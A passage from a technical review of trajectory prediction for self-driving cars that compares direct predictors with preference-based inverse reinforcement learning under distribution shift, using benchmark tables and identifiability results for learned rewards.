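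The paper tested this by adding the previous action to the input of imitators in simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the imitators with the extra input had a lower error on held-back demonstrations but played worse. The paper also reproduces a result from a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's own past track had a better validation score than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When driving, however, it covered 54% of the other network's distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a great deal, but the network with the track did worse on all three driving measures.

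*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known variants of shortcut learning. In the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a network that receives past observations learns to repeat the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the copycat problem as a widespread special case of causal confusion. Each variant has so far needed its own remedy. For the robot policies in the 2026 paper, copying the input solves the imitation problem exactly, so more data would not remove the shortcut.

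It is less clear how far this carries over to trajectory prediction. An imitator that drives a car affects its own future inputs, so its mistakes feed back into it. A predictor scored against recordings always receives a real person's past motion, and assuming that motion will continue gives a sensible forecast for the next few seconds most of the time. This forecast goes wrong mainly at moments such as the second before a driver brakes or pulls away, which are rare in the data but matter a lot to a nearby car. The network can also learn shortcuts that depend on the place. If nearly everyone at the training junctions turns right from a certain lane, it can predict a right turn from the lane alone and ignore signs that a driver is about to do something else.

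### One recorded future per scene

A recording of a driver yielding at a merge does not show whether the driver could realistically have gone first, or how close they came to doing so. The network can estimate the probability of going first only by combining similar scenes. If 30 of 100 drivers in similar positions went first, a confidence of 0.3 in that option gives the lowest average loss. For an unfamiliar situation, the training data may contain no similar scenes. The network's confidences then depend on the training scenes nearest to the new one in its internal representation, which may resemble it in ways that matter little to the driver's choice.

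Preference-based predictors also learn from one outcome per scene, but their training compares that outcome with alternatives on the same road. If the features and sampled alternatives are sensible, this comparison gives some information about what the driver rejected. A direct predictor gets that information only from other drivers in other scenes.

### Three held-out tails of the Waymo data

Navarro and colleagues have made the most systematic measurement of what direct predictors lose. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, compares a random split of Waymo scenes with the three deliberate splits mentioned earlier, each time with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Each deliberate split ranks or groups the scenes by a single property and holds out one end of the distribution:

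- **Irrelevant road users.** Human annotators had marked which road users influence the recording car. The test set consists of the scenes with the most unmarked road users, up to several hundred in one scene, and the researchers delete them before testing.
- **Safety relevance.** A score based on how close road users come to a conflict ranks the scenes from the recording car's point of view, and the top 15% form the test set.
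- **Road layout.** An algorithm converts each map into a graph, summarises its shape and sorts the maps into ten clusters. The most sharply separated clusters form the test set.

The table gives minFDE6 in metres, first on the validation scenes and then on the test scenes. The naive network is the crude one described earlier.

| Model (parameters) | Random split | Irrelevant road users | Safety relevance | Road layout |
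|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (0.6 million) | 10.56 → 10.69 | 11.36 → 12.76 | 10.96 → 11.29 | 8.04 → 7.68 |
| AutoBot (1.5 million) | 2.52 → 2.50 | 2.63 → 3.34 | 2.76 → 3.35 | 2.53 → 3.46 |
| SceneTransformer (7.6 million) | 4.28 → 4.33 | 4.43 → 5.45 | 3.83 → 4.14 | 3.88 → 4.56 |
| Wayformer (15.1 million) | 2.31 → 2.33 | 2.43 → 2.94 | 2.11 → 2.36 | 2.72 → 2.93 |
| MTR (27.2 million) | 3.32 → 3.32 | 3.24 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.52 | 3.24 → 3.49 |

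The average increases given earlier (21%, 11% and 13%) include the naive network. For the four transformers alone they are 23%, 13% and 17%, against 0.4% for the random split.

The first of these figures may only partly reflect a shortcut. The naive network's error also rose by 12%, even though it receives no information about other road users, so the busiest scenes must be harder to predict. That could account for about half of the transformers' loss of accuracy. The remaining gap of 11 percentage points suggests that they were relying on irrelevant traffic.

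The road-layout test is more convincing because its held-out roads are simpler than the training roads. AutoBot, the smallest transformer, lost 37%, SceneTransformer 17%, and Wayformer and MTR about 8% each. Bigger models also lost less in the test with irrelevant road users, though not in the safety test. This is only weak evidence that size helps, because the four models also differ in design and each was trained only once.

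In the safety test, the collision rate rose by 26% on average and by 30% for the transformers, although displacement error rose less than in the other two tests. In the test that deleted irrelevant road users, collision rates fell by more than a third for the three larger transformers, probably because there were fewer vehicles left to hit.

Navarro and colleagues' benchmark measures how much accuracy direct predictors lose. They tested no preference-based predictor, so their results don't show whether inferring preferences would have reduced the loss.

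### Why the most accurate models look the least stable

The benchmark summarises its results in two scores, both ratios of errors in which higher is better. Quality is the naive network's error divided by the model's error. Stability is the model's error under the random split divided by its error under the shifted split. Navarro and colleagues compute each ratio for the validation and test sets, take the geometric mean of the two, and average the results over five measures, including miss rate and collision rate.

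For Wayformer's minFDE on the road-layout split, quality is √(8.04/2.72 × 7.68/2.93), or about 2.8. Stability is √(2.31/2.72 × 2.33/2.93), or about 0.82. Averaged over all five measures and the three shifted splits, the scores are:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

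The two rankings are nearly opposite. The naive network does not take maps or traffic as input, so unfamiliar maps and traffic cannot distort its predictions. The transformers get most of their accuracy from that context and lose part of the benefit when it changes.

Part of the reversal comes from measuring losses as percentages, which makes them look smaller for a model that starts with a large error. In the test with irrelevant road users, the naive network's error grew by 1.4 metres, or 12%, while Wayformer's grew by only 0.5 metres, or 21%.

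The stability score also mixes robustness with the difficulty of the scenes. The naive network scores 1.19 on the road-layout split, largely because those roads are easy. Wayformer scores 1.03 on the safety split even though its minFDE is 11% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. Removing the most dangerous scenes from the validation set made that set easier, which raised the score.

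AutoBot ranks second on quality because of its low collision rate, and MTR would overtake it if that measure were left out. The low rate is hard to interpret. Under the random split, AutoBot's minADE is 2.48 metres, almost the same as its minFDE, while Wayformer's minADE is 0.88 metres. A trajectory that ends in roughly the right place but strays by 2.5 metres on the way may avoid other cars for reasons that have little to do with predicting them well.

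### Dangerous scenes and new combinations

The safety split adapts an earlier test, *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), which found a much starker contrast between displacement error and collisions. *SafeShift* scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes for danger and held out the top 20%. Part of the score comes from simulating one road user continuing along its lane at constant speed while the others move as recorded. A scene where a driver prevented trouble by braking early therefore still counts as dangerous.

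On the held-out scenes, MTR's minFDE stayed at 1.59 metres and its minADE rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, but its collisions per predicted trajectory rose from 0.044 to 0.100. Displacement error alone would not have revealed the shift. Tighter traffic explains part of the increase in collisions, since overlaps in the recorded tracks also became more frequent, from 0.005 to 0.017. After subtracting the recorded rate, MTR's excess still more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.083.

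Stoler and colleagues then gave dangerous scenes more weight in training, added the what-if score to the input, and trained the confidences to favour candidates that avoid collisions. This reduced MTR's collision rate on the held-out scenes to 0.086, but its minFDE rose to 1.91 metres, which suggests that avoiding collisions and matching recorded endpoints compete to some degree.

An unseen situation can also combine familiar elements, such as a type of junction and a type of traffic that each appeared in training but never together. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) described about 500,000 Waymo trajectories by the vehicle's own situation (speed, lane, distance to a stop sign) and, separately, by the road users around it. It sorted each set of descriptions into 11 clusters for each type of road user, then trained a small version of MTR (2.5 million parameters) on some of the pairings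 of clusters.

When the test pairings were new but both halves had appeared in training, minADE was almost unchanged and minFDE rose by 8%. When at least one half was new, minADE rose by 8% and minFDE by 19%. A simple extrapolation of past motion did about 20% worse on both test sets than on their validation sets, so a difference in difficulty probably does not explain why the two results differ. Averaged across minADE, minFDE and BrierFDE, the increases were 5.0% and 14.7%. Stoler and colleagues reduced these to 2.8% and 11.5% by adding a layer of small sub-networks that the model can recombine and an extra task of estimating how hard each case is.

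Direct predictors lose a modest amount of accuracy when a situation combines familiar elements in a new way, and more when it includes an element that was absent from their training data.

### Other datasets and other cities

The splits so far all use Waymo data, with the same sensors, labels and six cities. Models lose far more accuracy when they move to another dataset. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo recordings to a common format and trained three models on each dataset. The table gives MTR's BrierFDE in metres.

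| Trained on | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1.8 million | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.0 million | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

On Argoverse 2, the model trained on Waymo data had 75% higher error than the model trained on Argoverse 2, despite training on ten times as many examples. Wayformer and AutoBot show the same pattern. Datasets also differ in how their makers track vehicles and draw maps, so some of this loss may have little to do with how people drive.

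To reduce that problem, Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on single cities within one dataset, nuPlan, with 10,000 samples from each.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Models still lose a lot of accuracy in a new city, and the loss depends on the direction of transfer. The Pittsburgh model did nearly as well in Boston as Boston's own model, but the Boston model's error in Pittsburgh was 71% higher than that of Pittsburgh's own model. Feng and colleagues attribute Singapore's poor transfer to driving on the left, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh, where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore.

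Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, looked for a way to estimate in advance how much accuracy a predictor would lose on a new dataset. They trained one network to summarise scenes from 24 datasets, some of them of pedestrians only, and represented each dataset as a set of points in the network's internal space. Across 552 ordered pairs of datasets, the distance between the two sets of points correlated strongly with how well a predictor transferred from one dataset to the other. Their distance measure depends on direction, because a varied dataset may cover a narrow one without the reverse being true. The size of the loss is therefore partly predictable, and a single figure for "performance on unseen data" means little unless the reader knows how far those data are from the training data.

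Newer designs have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The network in *RetroMotion*, trained on Waymo data and tested on Argoverse 2, had a BrierFDE of 3.51 metres, compared with 3.63 for MTR and 3.60 for Wayformer in the UniTraj results. It missed the true endpoint by more than 2 metres in 31% of cases, compared with 44% for MTR and 45% for Wayformer. AutoBot had the lowest BrierFDE, 3.23 metres, even though it is the smallest of UniTraj's three models and was the least accurate of them when trained and tested on Waymo data. MTR reaches a BrierFDE of 2.08 metres when trained on Argoverse 2 itself.

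Other models' rankings also change on unfamiliar data, as AutoBot's did. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that models trained on Argoverse 2 changed rank when tested on Waymo data, and that one network's displacement error rose by 61.5%. Leading on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will lead on other data.

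### Whether more data closes the gap

Waymo has published the largest study of scale. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters on recordings from 447,000 hours of human driving. The models use the step-by-step approach of MotionLM. The prediction loss L fell smoothly with the amount of computation C, following

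L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation removes. The best use of ten times the computation was a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many training examples. Failures in simulated driving became rarer too.

Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the floor might come from drivers' inherent unpredictability, overlapping training examples, the limits of the dataset or information missing from the input, but they leave the question open. For the same amount of computation, the best motion model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suspect that driving needs more examples because the data contain so few of its less common situations.

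These curves show that scale improves average prediction, but they do not measure accuracy in cities or on types of road missing from the training data. A larger fleet dataset contains more rare events, so fewer situations remain unseen, which helps a company that drives where it collects data. It does not necessarily make the model more accurate in the situations that are still missing. In the ControlledShifts road-layout test, for example, a model trained on varied and complicated roads still got worse on simple ones.

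*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that larger motion models improved markedly only with enough training data. In the UniTraj experiment, pooling all three datasets cut MTR's error on nuScenes from 2.86 to 2.27 metres, while the error of AutoBot, which has a fortieth of the parameters, fell only from 3.36 to 3.07 metres.

MTR trained on the pooled data improved most on manoeuvres that nuScenes rarely contains. Its error fell from 8.13 to 2.98 metres on right-hand U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on driving straight. On the trajectories that depart most from a simple extrapolation, its error barely fell, from 4.25 to 4.20.

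To test the effect of variety separately from the amount of data, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each dataset. The model trained on Waymo data still had the lowest average error across the three test sets, at 3.89 metres, compared with 4.21 for Argoverse 2 and 4.91 for nuScenes. They attribute this to the greater variety of the Waymo recordings, which have about twice the share of turns.

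Comparing this experiment with the full-sized one shows that a small sample from the same dataset as the test set was more useful than a much larger one from Waymo. Increasing the Waymo training data from 30,000 to 1.8 million samples lowered AutoBot's error on Argoverse 2 from 4.04 to 3.23 metres, but training on 30,000 Argoverse 2 samples gave an error of 2.90 metres. On nuScenes, the error was 3.38 metres with 30,000 nuScenes samples and 3.73 metres with 1.8 million from Waymo. Samples from the test set's own dataset are also labelled in the same way as the test set, which inflates their advantage by an unknown amount.

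Other studies also found that the choice of data matters. *DeepUrban* is a collection of drone recordings from busy city streets. Adding its scenes from a site in Munich to the nuScenes training set reduced error on nuScenes by up to 44%, according to *DeepUrban* (2026). *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

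Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, makes the strongest claim for variety in training data. Jaiswal trained networks to predict their own internal summary of the next two seconds of traffic, and used the size of the error as a "surprise" score. On Argoverse 2 validation scenes, average surprise was 0.273 for a network trained on 63,000 nuPlan scenes and 16.5% lower, at 0.228, for one trained on 63,000 scenes from a mixture of nuPlan and Argoverse 2. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

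However, the comparison does not test unseen places. The mixture is a random sample from a pool of 63,000 nuPlan and 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes, so about three quarters of it comes from Argoverse 2, the same dataset as the test scenes. nuPlan, supposedly a single geography, also covers several cities, including Singapore. Jaiswal points out that a network trained on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes alone had higher surprise (0.264) than the mixed one, which favours variety. But that result comes from one run of a training process that became unstable. Surprise is also an error measured in each network's own internal units, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more accurate predicted positions.

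The pooled UniTraj models and the nuScenes result in *DeepUrban* both relied on training sets that included data from the dataset used for testing, so models that never trained on the target dataset provide better evidence. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Wayformer and MTR, trained on Waymo data, made promising predictions on nuPlan without further training, and attributes this to the size and variety of the Waymo recordings. Two networks trained to fill in hidden parts of the Waymo scenes did poorly on the same test, so the data alone did not guarantee transfer.

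## When should inferred preferences carry over to a new road?

Direct predictors lose accuracy on roads that their training data do not cover. The argument that preference-based predictors should lose less has four premises:

1. Drivers have the same preferences on the new road as on the roads in the recordings.
2. The recordings contain enough information to identify those preferences.
3. Drivers choose in the way the model assumes, for example as noisily rational planners.
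4. On the new road, the planner can find the trajectory that such a driver would choose.

If all four hold, the predictions should be good on any road. But any one of them can fail while the others hold, and a good fit to the training data is weak evidence for any of them.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects the case for inferring preferences to the work of the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a model fitted to their old behaviour forecasts badly. Similarly, a model that reproduces how drivers behave at a junction with traffic lights may be useless once the lights are gone, whereas a model of what the drivers want could still work.

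### Do drivers want the same things on the new road?

A driver might keep at least a car's width from other vehicles on a dual carriageway but pass parked cars on a narrow street with 50 centimetres to spare. A reward with a steep penalty for coming within a car's width of another vehicle, like the one Sun and colleagues use, fits the carriageway driving well. On the narrow street, it predicts that the driver will slow to a crawl or stop.

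The driver's preferences may not have changed. Perhaps the driver dislikes the risk of a collision, and passing half a metre from a parked car at low speed is not very risky. A reward based on risk would then fit both roads with the same weights, while a reward based on distance would need new weights for each. So whether preferences are stable depends partly on the features the engineer picked to describe them.

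No choice of features will help if the new road has different drivers, or the same drivers in a different mood. Commuters late for work probably trade safety against time differently than they do on a Sunday.

### Two rules that fit the same lane

Suppose every lane in the training data is 3.5 metres wide and drivers keep to the middle. The rules "stay at the lane centre" and "stay 1.75 metres from the kerb" then predict the same position, and more data of this kind would not show which one drivers follow. In a 5-metre lane, the lane-centre rule puts the car 2.5 metres from the kerb, while the kerb rule puts it 1.75 metres away.

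Including both features in the reward does not solve the problem, because the fit to the training data depends only on the sum of the two weights. Any split with the same sum fits equally well. A penalty on the squares of the weights would make them equal and put the car 2.125 metres from the kerb, a position that neither rule predicts.

A direct predictor faces the same ambiguity. Its map input includes both edges of the lane, and a network that measures from the kerb has the same training error as one that measures from the centre. Which one it learns depends on the network's design and how it is optimised. In a preference-based predictor, an engineer usually settles this when choosing the features. Sun and colleagues measure sideways position from the lane centre, so their model would predict 2.5 metres. That may well be the better guess, but it comes from their choice of feature rather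 than from the recordings.

Recordings from a lane of another width would distinguish the two rules if the width is different enough. The rules differ by 25 centimetres in a 3-metre lane but by only 5 centimetres in a 3.4-metre lane. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of vehicles, so telling the rules apart in the 3.4-metre lane takes 25 times as many vehicles as in the 3-metre lane. Small errors also grow when the model extrapolates. If the average position in the 3.4-metre lane is wrong by 2 centimetres, a straight line through the average positions at the two widths will be wrong by 30 centimetres in the 5-metre lane.

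### Reward shaping

More varied lanes would remove that ambiguity. Another kind remains even if the recordings reveal exactly how likely a driver is to take each action in each situation, as long as they all come from one environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a result from 1999 on reward shaping. Take any reward r and define a new one:

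r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the driver values the future, and Φ can be any function of the situation. The new reward adds a bonus when the driver reaches a situation with a high Φ and subtracts it when the driver leaves. Along a whole route these bonuses cancel, apart from a term for the starting point, so the best behaviour stays the same.

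Suppose a driver wants to get home, which is worth 10 points. In the training town, a right turn at the junction leads to the home street and a left turn elsewhere. Let Φ be 8 on the home street and 0 everywhere else, and let γ be 1. The shaped reward gives 8 points for turning right and the remaining 2 for arriving. In a second town with the same junction, the left turn leads home.

| Town | Route | True reward | Learned reward |
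|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Right, arrives home | 0 + 10 = 10 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Training | Left, ends up elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| New | Right, ends up elsewhere | 0 | 8 |
| New | Left, arrives home | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Both rewards fit the training town perfectly, but in the new town the learned one sends the driver the wrong way because it attaches the 8 points to turning right. A model that calculated the points from where each turn leads would give the correct route 10 points in both towns.

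In the extreme case, the learned reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the demonstrator took it. Fu and colleagues show that their method converges to this reward when nothing restricts the reward's form. Planning with it reproduces the old behaviour, so the method amounts to behaviour cloning with an extra step.

The hand-built rewards of Sun and colleagues and Wu and colleagues are less vulnerable to shaping, because a weighted sum of four to seven physical features cannot express most choices of Φ. A neural network that learns its own reward can express many more. Restricting the reward to a few features helps only if they are the right ones, and the lane example shows that the recordings may not be enough to confirm that.

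### Learning a reward from one environment

Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward learned in one environment equals the true reward up to a constant and produces the right behaviour under any dynamics. Their proof assumes that both rewards depend only on the situation, not on the action. It also assumes that chains of links connect all the situations, where two situations are linked if some third one can lead to either of them in a single step.

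They tested this on simulated robots. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall moved between training and testing. Only their method with a reward that depended solely on the situation reached the goal consistently. With a directly copied policy, or with rewards that also depended on the action, the point followed the old route into the wall. In another task, they disabled two legs of a four-legged robot after training. With the situation-only reward, the robot learned a new crawling gait and scored 130, compared with −59 for the copied policy and 316 for a robot trained on the true reward.

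Restricting the reward to the situation alone can lower performance when nothing changes. On a standard running task without transfer, the situation-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, call the restriction a strict assumption and try to learn rewards that can include actions but contain little information about the dynamics.

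The restriction looks wrong for driving, because drivers seem to care how hard they brake and how sharply they steer. The rewards in Sun et al. and Wu et al. both include acceleration and jerk.

### Learning a reward from two environments

Cao and colleagues show that, without that restriction, behaviour in a single environment does not reveal how much the driver values being in each situation. With four situations and three possible actions in each, there are 12 rewards to find. The driver's action probabilities add up to 1 in each situation, so they supply only two independent numbers per situation, or eight in all. That leaves four numbers free, one for each situation, which correspond to those values.

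A second environment can supply the equations needed to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two demonstrators with the same reward usually determines that reward up to a constant, if they face different dynamics or discount the future at different rates. In the junction example, recordings from the second town would show the driver turning left, which would rule out a reward of 8 points for turning right.

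One environment can suffice even if the reward depends on more than the situation, provided that the reward does not change over time and the demonstrator plans up to a fixed end time with a known reward at the end. Prediction models do have a fixed end time, such as eight seconds, but researchers chose it, and drivers do not plan only up to that point.

All of this assumes exact knowledge of the action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city would work for another car in another city, given only a finite set of demonstrations. They construct two environments that differ just enough to meet the mathematical condition for identifying the reward, but in which the demonstrator's actions have almost no effect on what happens next.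 A reward with the opposite sign, which penalises everything the demonstrator likes, still fits the behaviour in both almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, that reward leads to very bad choices.

Stop-and-go traffic is an example of this problem in driving. Drivers who love speed and those who hate it move through a jam at the same pace, so recordings from two slightly different jams provide almost no evidence of how much drivers value speed.

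Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle θ, which is zero when the second adds no information about the reward. If the learned reward explains both demonstrators to within an error ε̂, the loss from using it in any other environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / (K sin²(θ/2))

where K depends on the problem. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. They tested the idea in a small grid world with winds from two directions, and the learned rewards did transfer better when stronger winds made the two training environments more different.

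The bound is too loose to certify a driving model. For the usual noisily rational demonstrator, 1/K includes the factor exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest reward, τ is how random the choices are, and H is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator looks ahead. At ten steps per second, one second of driving gives H = 10. If R and τ are both 1, that factor alone is then about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this is a worst case and better constants may exist.

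They also prove a more modest result, that a reward learned in a single training environment works in others that are similar enough, with an error that grows as the dynamics diverge. This result seems closest to what preference-based driving models need, since many new roads differ only moderately from old ones. It helps least on the unusual roads where direct predictors are also weakest.

### Two results from 2026

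Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider drivers recorded on a test track and a car that must operate on city streets. Estimating the reward on the track and then planning with it in the city carries any error from the first step into the second. They solve both steps together and prove that this cancels the leading effect of one source of error, the imperfect fit of the equations for the track. Errors in estimating the dynamics of either environment remain.

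The joint method was tested on a simulator of sepsis treatment, not on driving. When demonstrations were scarce, it cut the mean squared error in the estimated value of situations from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting decisions hardly improved, with the loss relative to the best policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

Their method needs an added assumption to select one reward from all those that fit, such as a fixed reward for one reference action in every situation. For example, an engineer might assume that coasting always has a reward of zero. If that assumption is wrong, the selected reward can be wrong for the city even though it fits.

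Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to collect demonstrations in. Their method tracks which parts of the reward are still uncertain and chooses the next demonstration where it would reduce that uncertainty most. They prove that the loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. If behaviour in an environment outside that set depends on a part of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, an error can remain there however many demonstrations are collected.

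In these tests, each method learned from 100 simulated demonstrations in randomly generated problems with 20 situations and five actions. The table gives each method's worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the evenly varied training sets, all pairs of environments were about equally different, while the unevenly varied sets mixed similar and very different environments.

| Method | Training environments | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied set | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied set |
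|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | Chosen actively | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward inference | Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Robust imitation | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward inference | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |

With a single training environment, inferring the reward worked less well than copying the behaviour, probably because a planner uses every part of the reward, including the parts that the demonstrations left undetermined. In the evenly varied set, training in several environments greatly improved both approaches, and the gap between them was small by comparison.

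The comparison also puts imitation at a greater disadvantage than it would have in driving. The imitators used one fixed policy everywhere and didn't know which environment they were in, whereas a direct trajectory predictor receives a map of the new road. The simulated demonstrators also followed the assumed model of choice exactly, which real drivers do not, and this favours preference inference.

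### Do ordinary traffic recordings meet the conditions?

| Result | Main assumptions | Ordinary traffic recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | The reward depends only on the situation, and all situations are linked | Doubtful, since drivers seem to mind braking and steering hard |
| Cao and colleagues | Exact action probabilities in two environments, the same reward in both, known discounting and randomness | No |
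| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | The same reward, no situation too rare, and either two very different environments or a new one close to the old | Partly; transfer to similar roads is the most realistic case |
| Hao and colleagues | A correct anchor, the same set of situations, and data from the new environment | Only if someone has already recorded the new road |
| Villin and colleagues | Known features, known randomness and a free choice of environments | Not for passive recordings; possible in a driving simulator |

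The hardest condition to meet is that the same reward applies in both environments. A drone films each vehicle once, at one site, and a fleet car usually records another driver for a few seconds, so comparing two sites means comparing different people. If drivers keep larger gaps at one roundabout than at another, the recordings don't show whether the cause is the road or the drivers. The proofs assume that preferences are stable in order to identify them from differences between environments, so they are not evidence of that stability. Recording the same volunteers on several very different roads would test it better than recording thousands of new drivers at one more junction.

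These proofs also fit driving imperfectly. They assume that both environments contain the same situations and actions, and that only the consequences of those actions differ. A new road mostly brings new situations, while the physics of the car stays the same. Features such as speed error and distance to the next car make old and new situations comparable, but this again depends on the engineer choosing them well.

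### When drivers do not choose as the model assumes

A reward can fit the recordings well and still be wrong because the model makes false assumptions about how drivers choose. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans warn that this is easy to miss when a model is trained only to predict the recorded actions. They list several things a model can get wrong, including what the person knows and is planning.

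Drone footage makes the first of these mistakes likely. Suppose a parked van blocks a driver's view at a junction, so the driver waits even though the road is clear. The drone can see past the van. If the model is fitted as though the driver could too, it will infer a preference for very large gaps in traffic and predict needless waiting at junctions with a good view.

A model can be wrong about a person's plans and still predict almost all of the training data. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A more realistic model that includes the goal but has a few details wrong may score lower. Similarly, a driver might stay behind a slow lorry for 99 seconds because the exit is just ahead. A model that infers a liking for lorries predicts nearly every second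 correctly, but fails on a road where the exit is 10 kilometres away and the driver overtakes.

They support the warning with an example from language modelling, where models based on grammatical trees predicted the next word less accurately than models that treated text as a plain sequence. A theory can be closer to the truth and still be less accurate on average if the cases where it helps are rare.

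Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations in which they knew the true reward to test the effect of a wrong model of choice. They gave simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control, then inferred the rewards from their behaviour. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess about the reward. Assuming the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, was better than assuming noisy rationality.

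The driving example also shows that good driving can reveal little about a driver's preferences. A far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether speed matters a lot or a little, because the best manoeuvre is the same. A short-sighted driver who wants speed starts to pass on the right, while one who cares less about speed merges and stays in lane. A model can infer the short-sighted drivers' preferences from this difference, but only if it accounts for their short-sightedness.

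### Is an approximately correct reward good enough?

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of choice are well known to be wrong in most applications. Preference-based prediction can tolerate some of this error because the inferred reward only has to produce roughly the right behaviour on the roads where the predictor will be used, even if it differs from the driver's true reward.

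Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give this reply some support in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first prove a discouraging result: for any set of recordings with continuous actions, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the assumed model by as little as desired, but for whom the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible. But the construction changes the probabilities of exactly the recorded actions and leaves those of almost identical actions unchanged, which is not how people's biases work.

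Their more hopeful result needs an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. A driver who cares more and more about keeping a gap should not at some point return to tailgating. Under this condition,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of choice

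where the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c describes how strongly the choices respond to the weights. Better models of drivers then lead to a tighter limit on the error in the weights. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in grid worlds and in a lunar landing game, including with recordings of real players.

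The condition is stricter than it sounds. On the empty road in the earlier worked example, closeness was zero for all three options, so its weight had no effect on the driver's choice and c would have to be zero. The proof might need only an average over many situations, but c would still be small if few recordings showed drivers reacting to other cars. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify the reward. They give no limit on errors in behaviour for an unknown test environment, because some environments magnify small errors in the reward.

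Steinhardt and Evans argue that these problems matter even to people who don't care about true values. They expect predictions about the person with the boring task to be poor as soon as a short cut to the goal appears. Both positions seem right, but for different roads. An approximate reward should predict well where the new road involves the same trade-offs as the recordings, such as a slightly tighter bend or a longer merging lane. The recordings give its predictions much less support where the new road offers an option that recorded drivers never had.

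### Can the planner find the right trajectory?

Even a nearly perfect reward can produce a poor prediction if the planner returns a single trajectory. Suppose a driver can pass an obstacle on either side, with a reward of −2.00 for the left and −2.01 for the right. The noisily rational model gives each side a probability of about 50%, and a small error in the weights barely changes that. The same error can make a planner that returns only the best option switch sides, moving the predicted path by several metres.

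The planner's search may also settle on the wrong option, such as pulling in behind another car at a merge when pulling in ahead would score better. The proofs assume that the planner finds the best behaviour, and Villin and colleagues tested only problems small enough to solve exactly.

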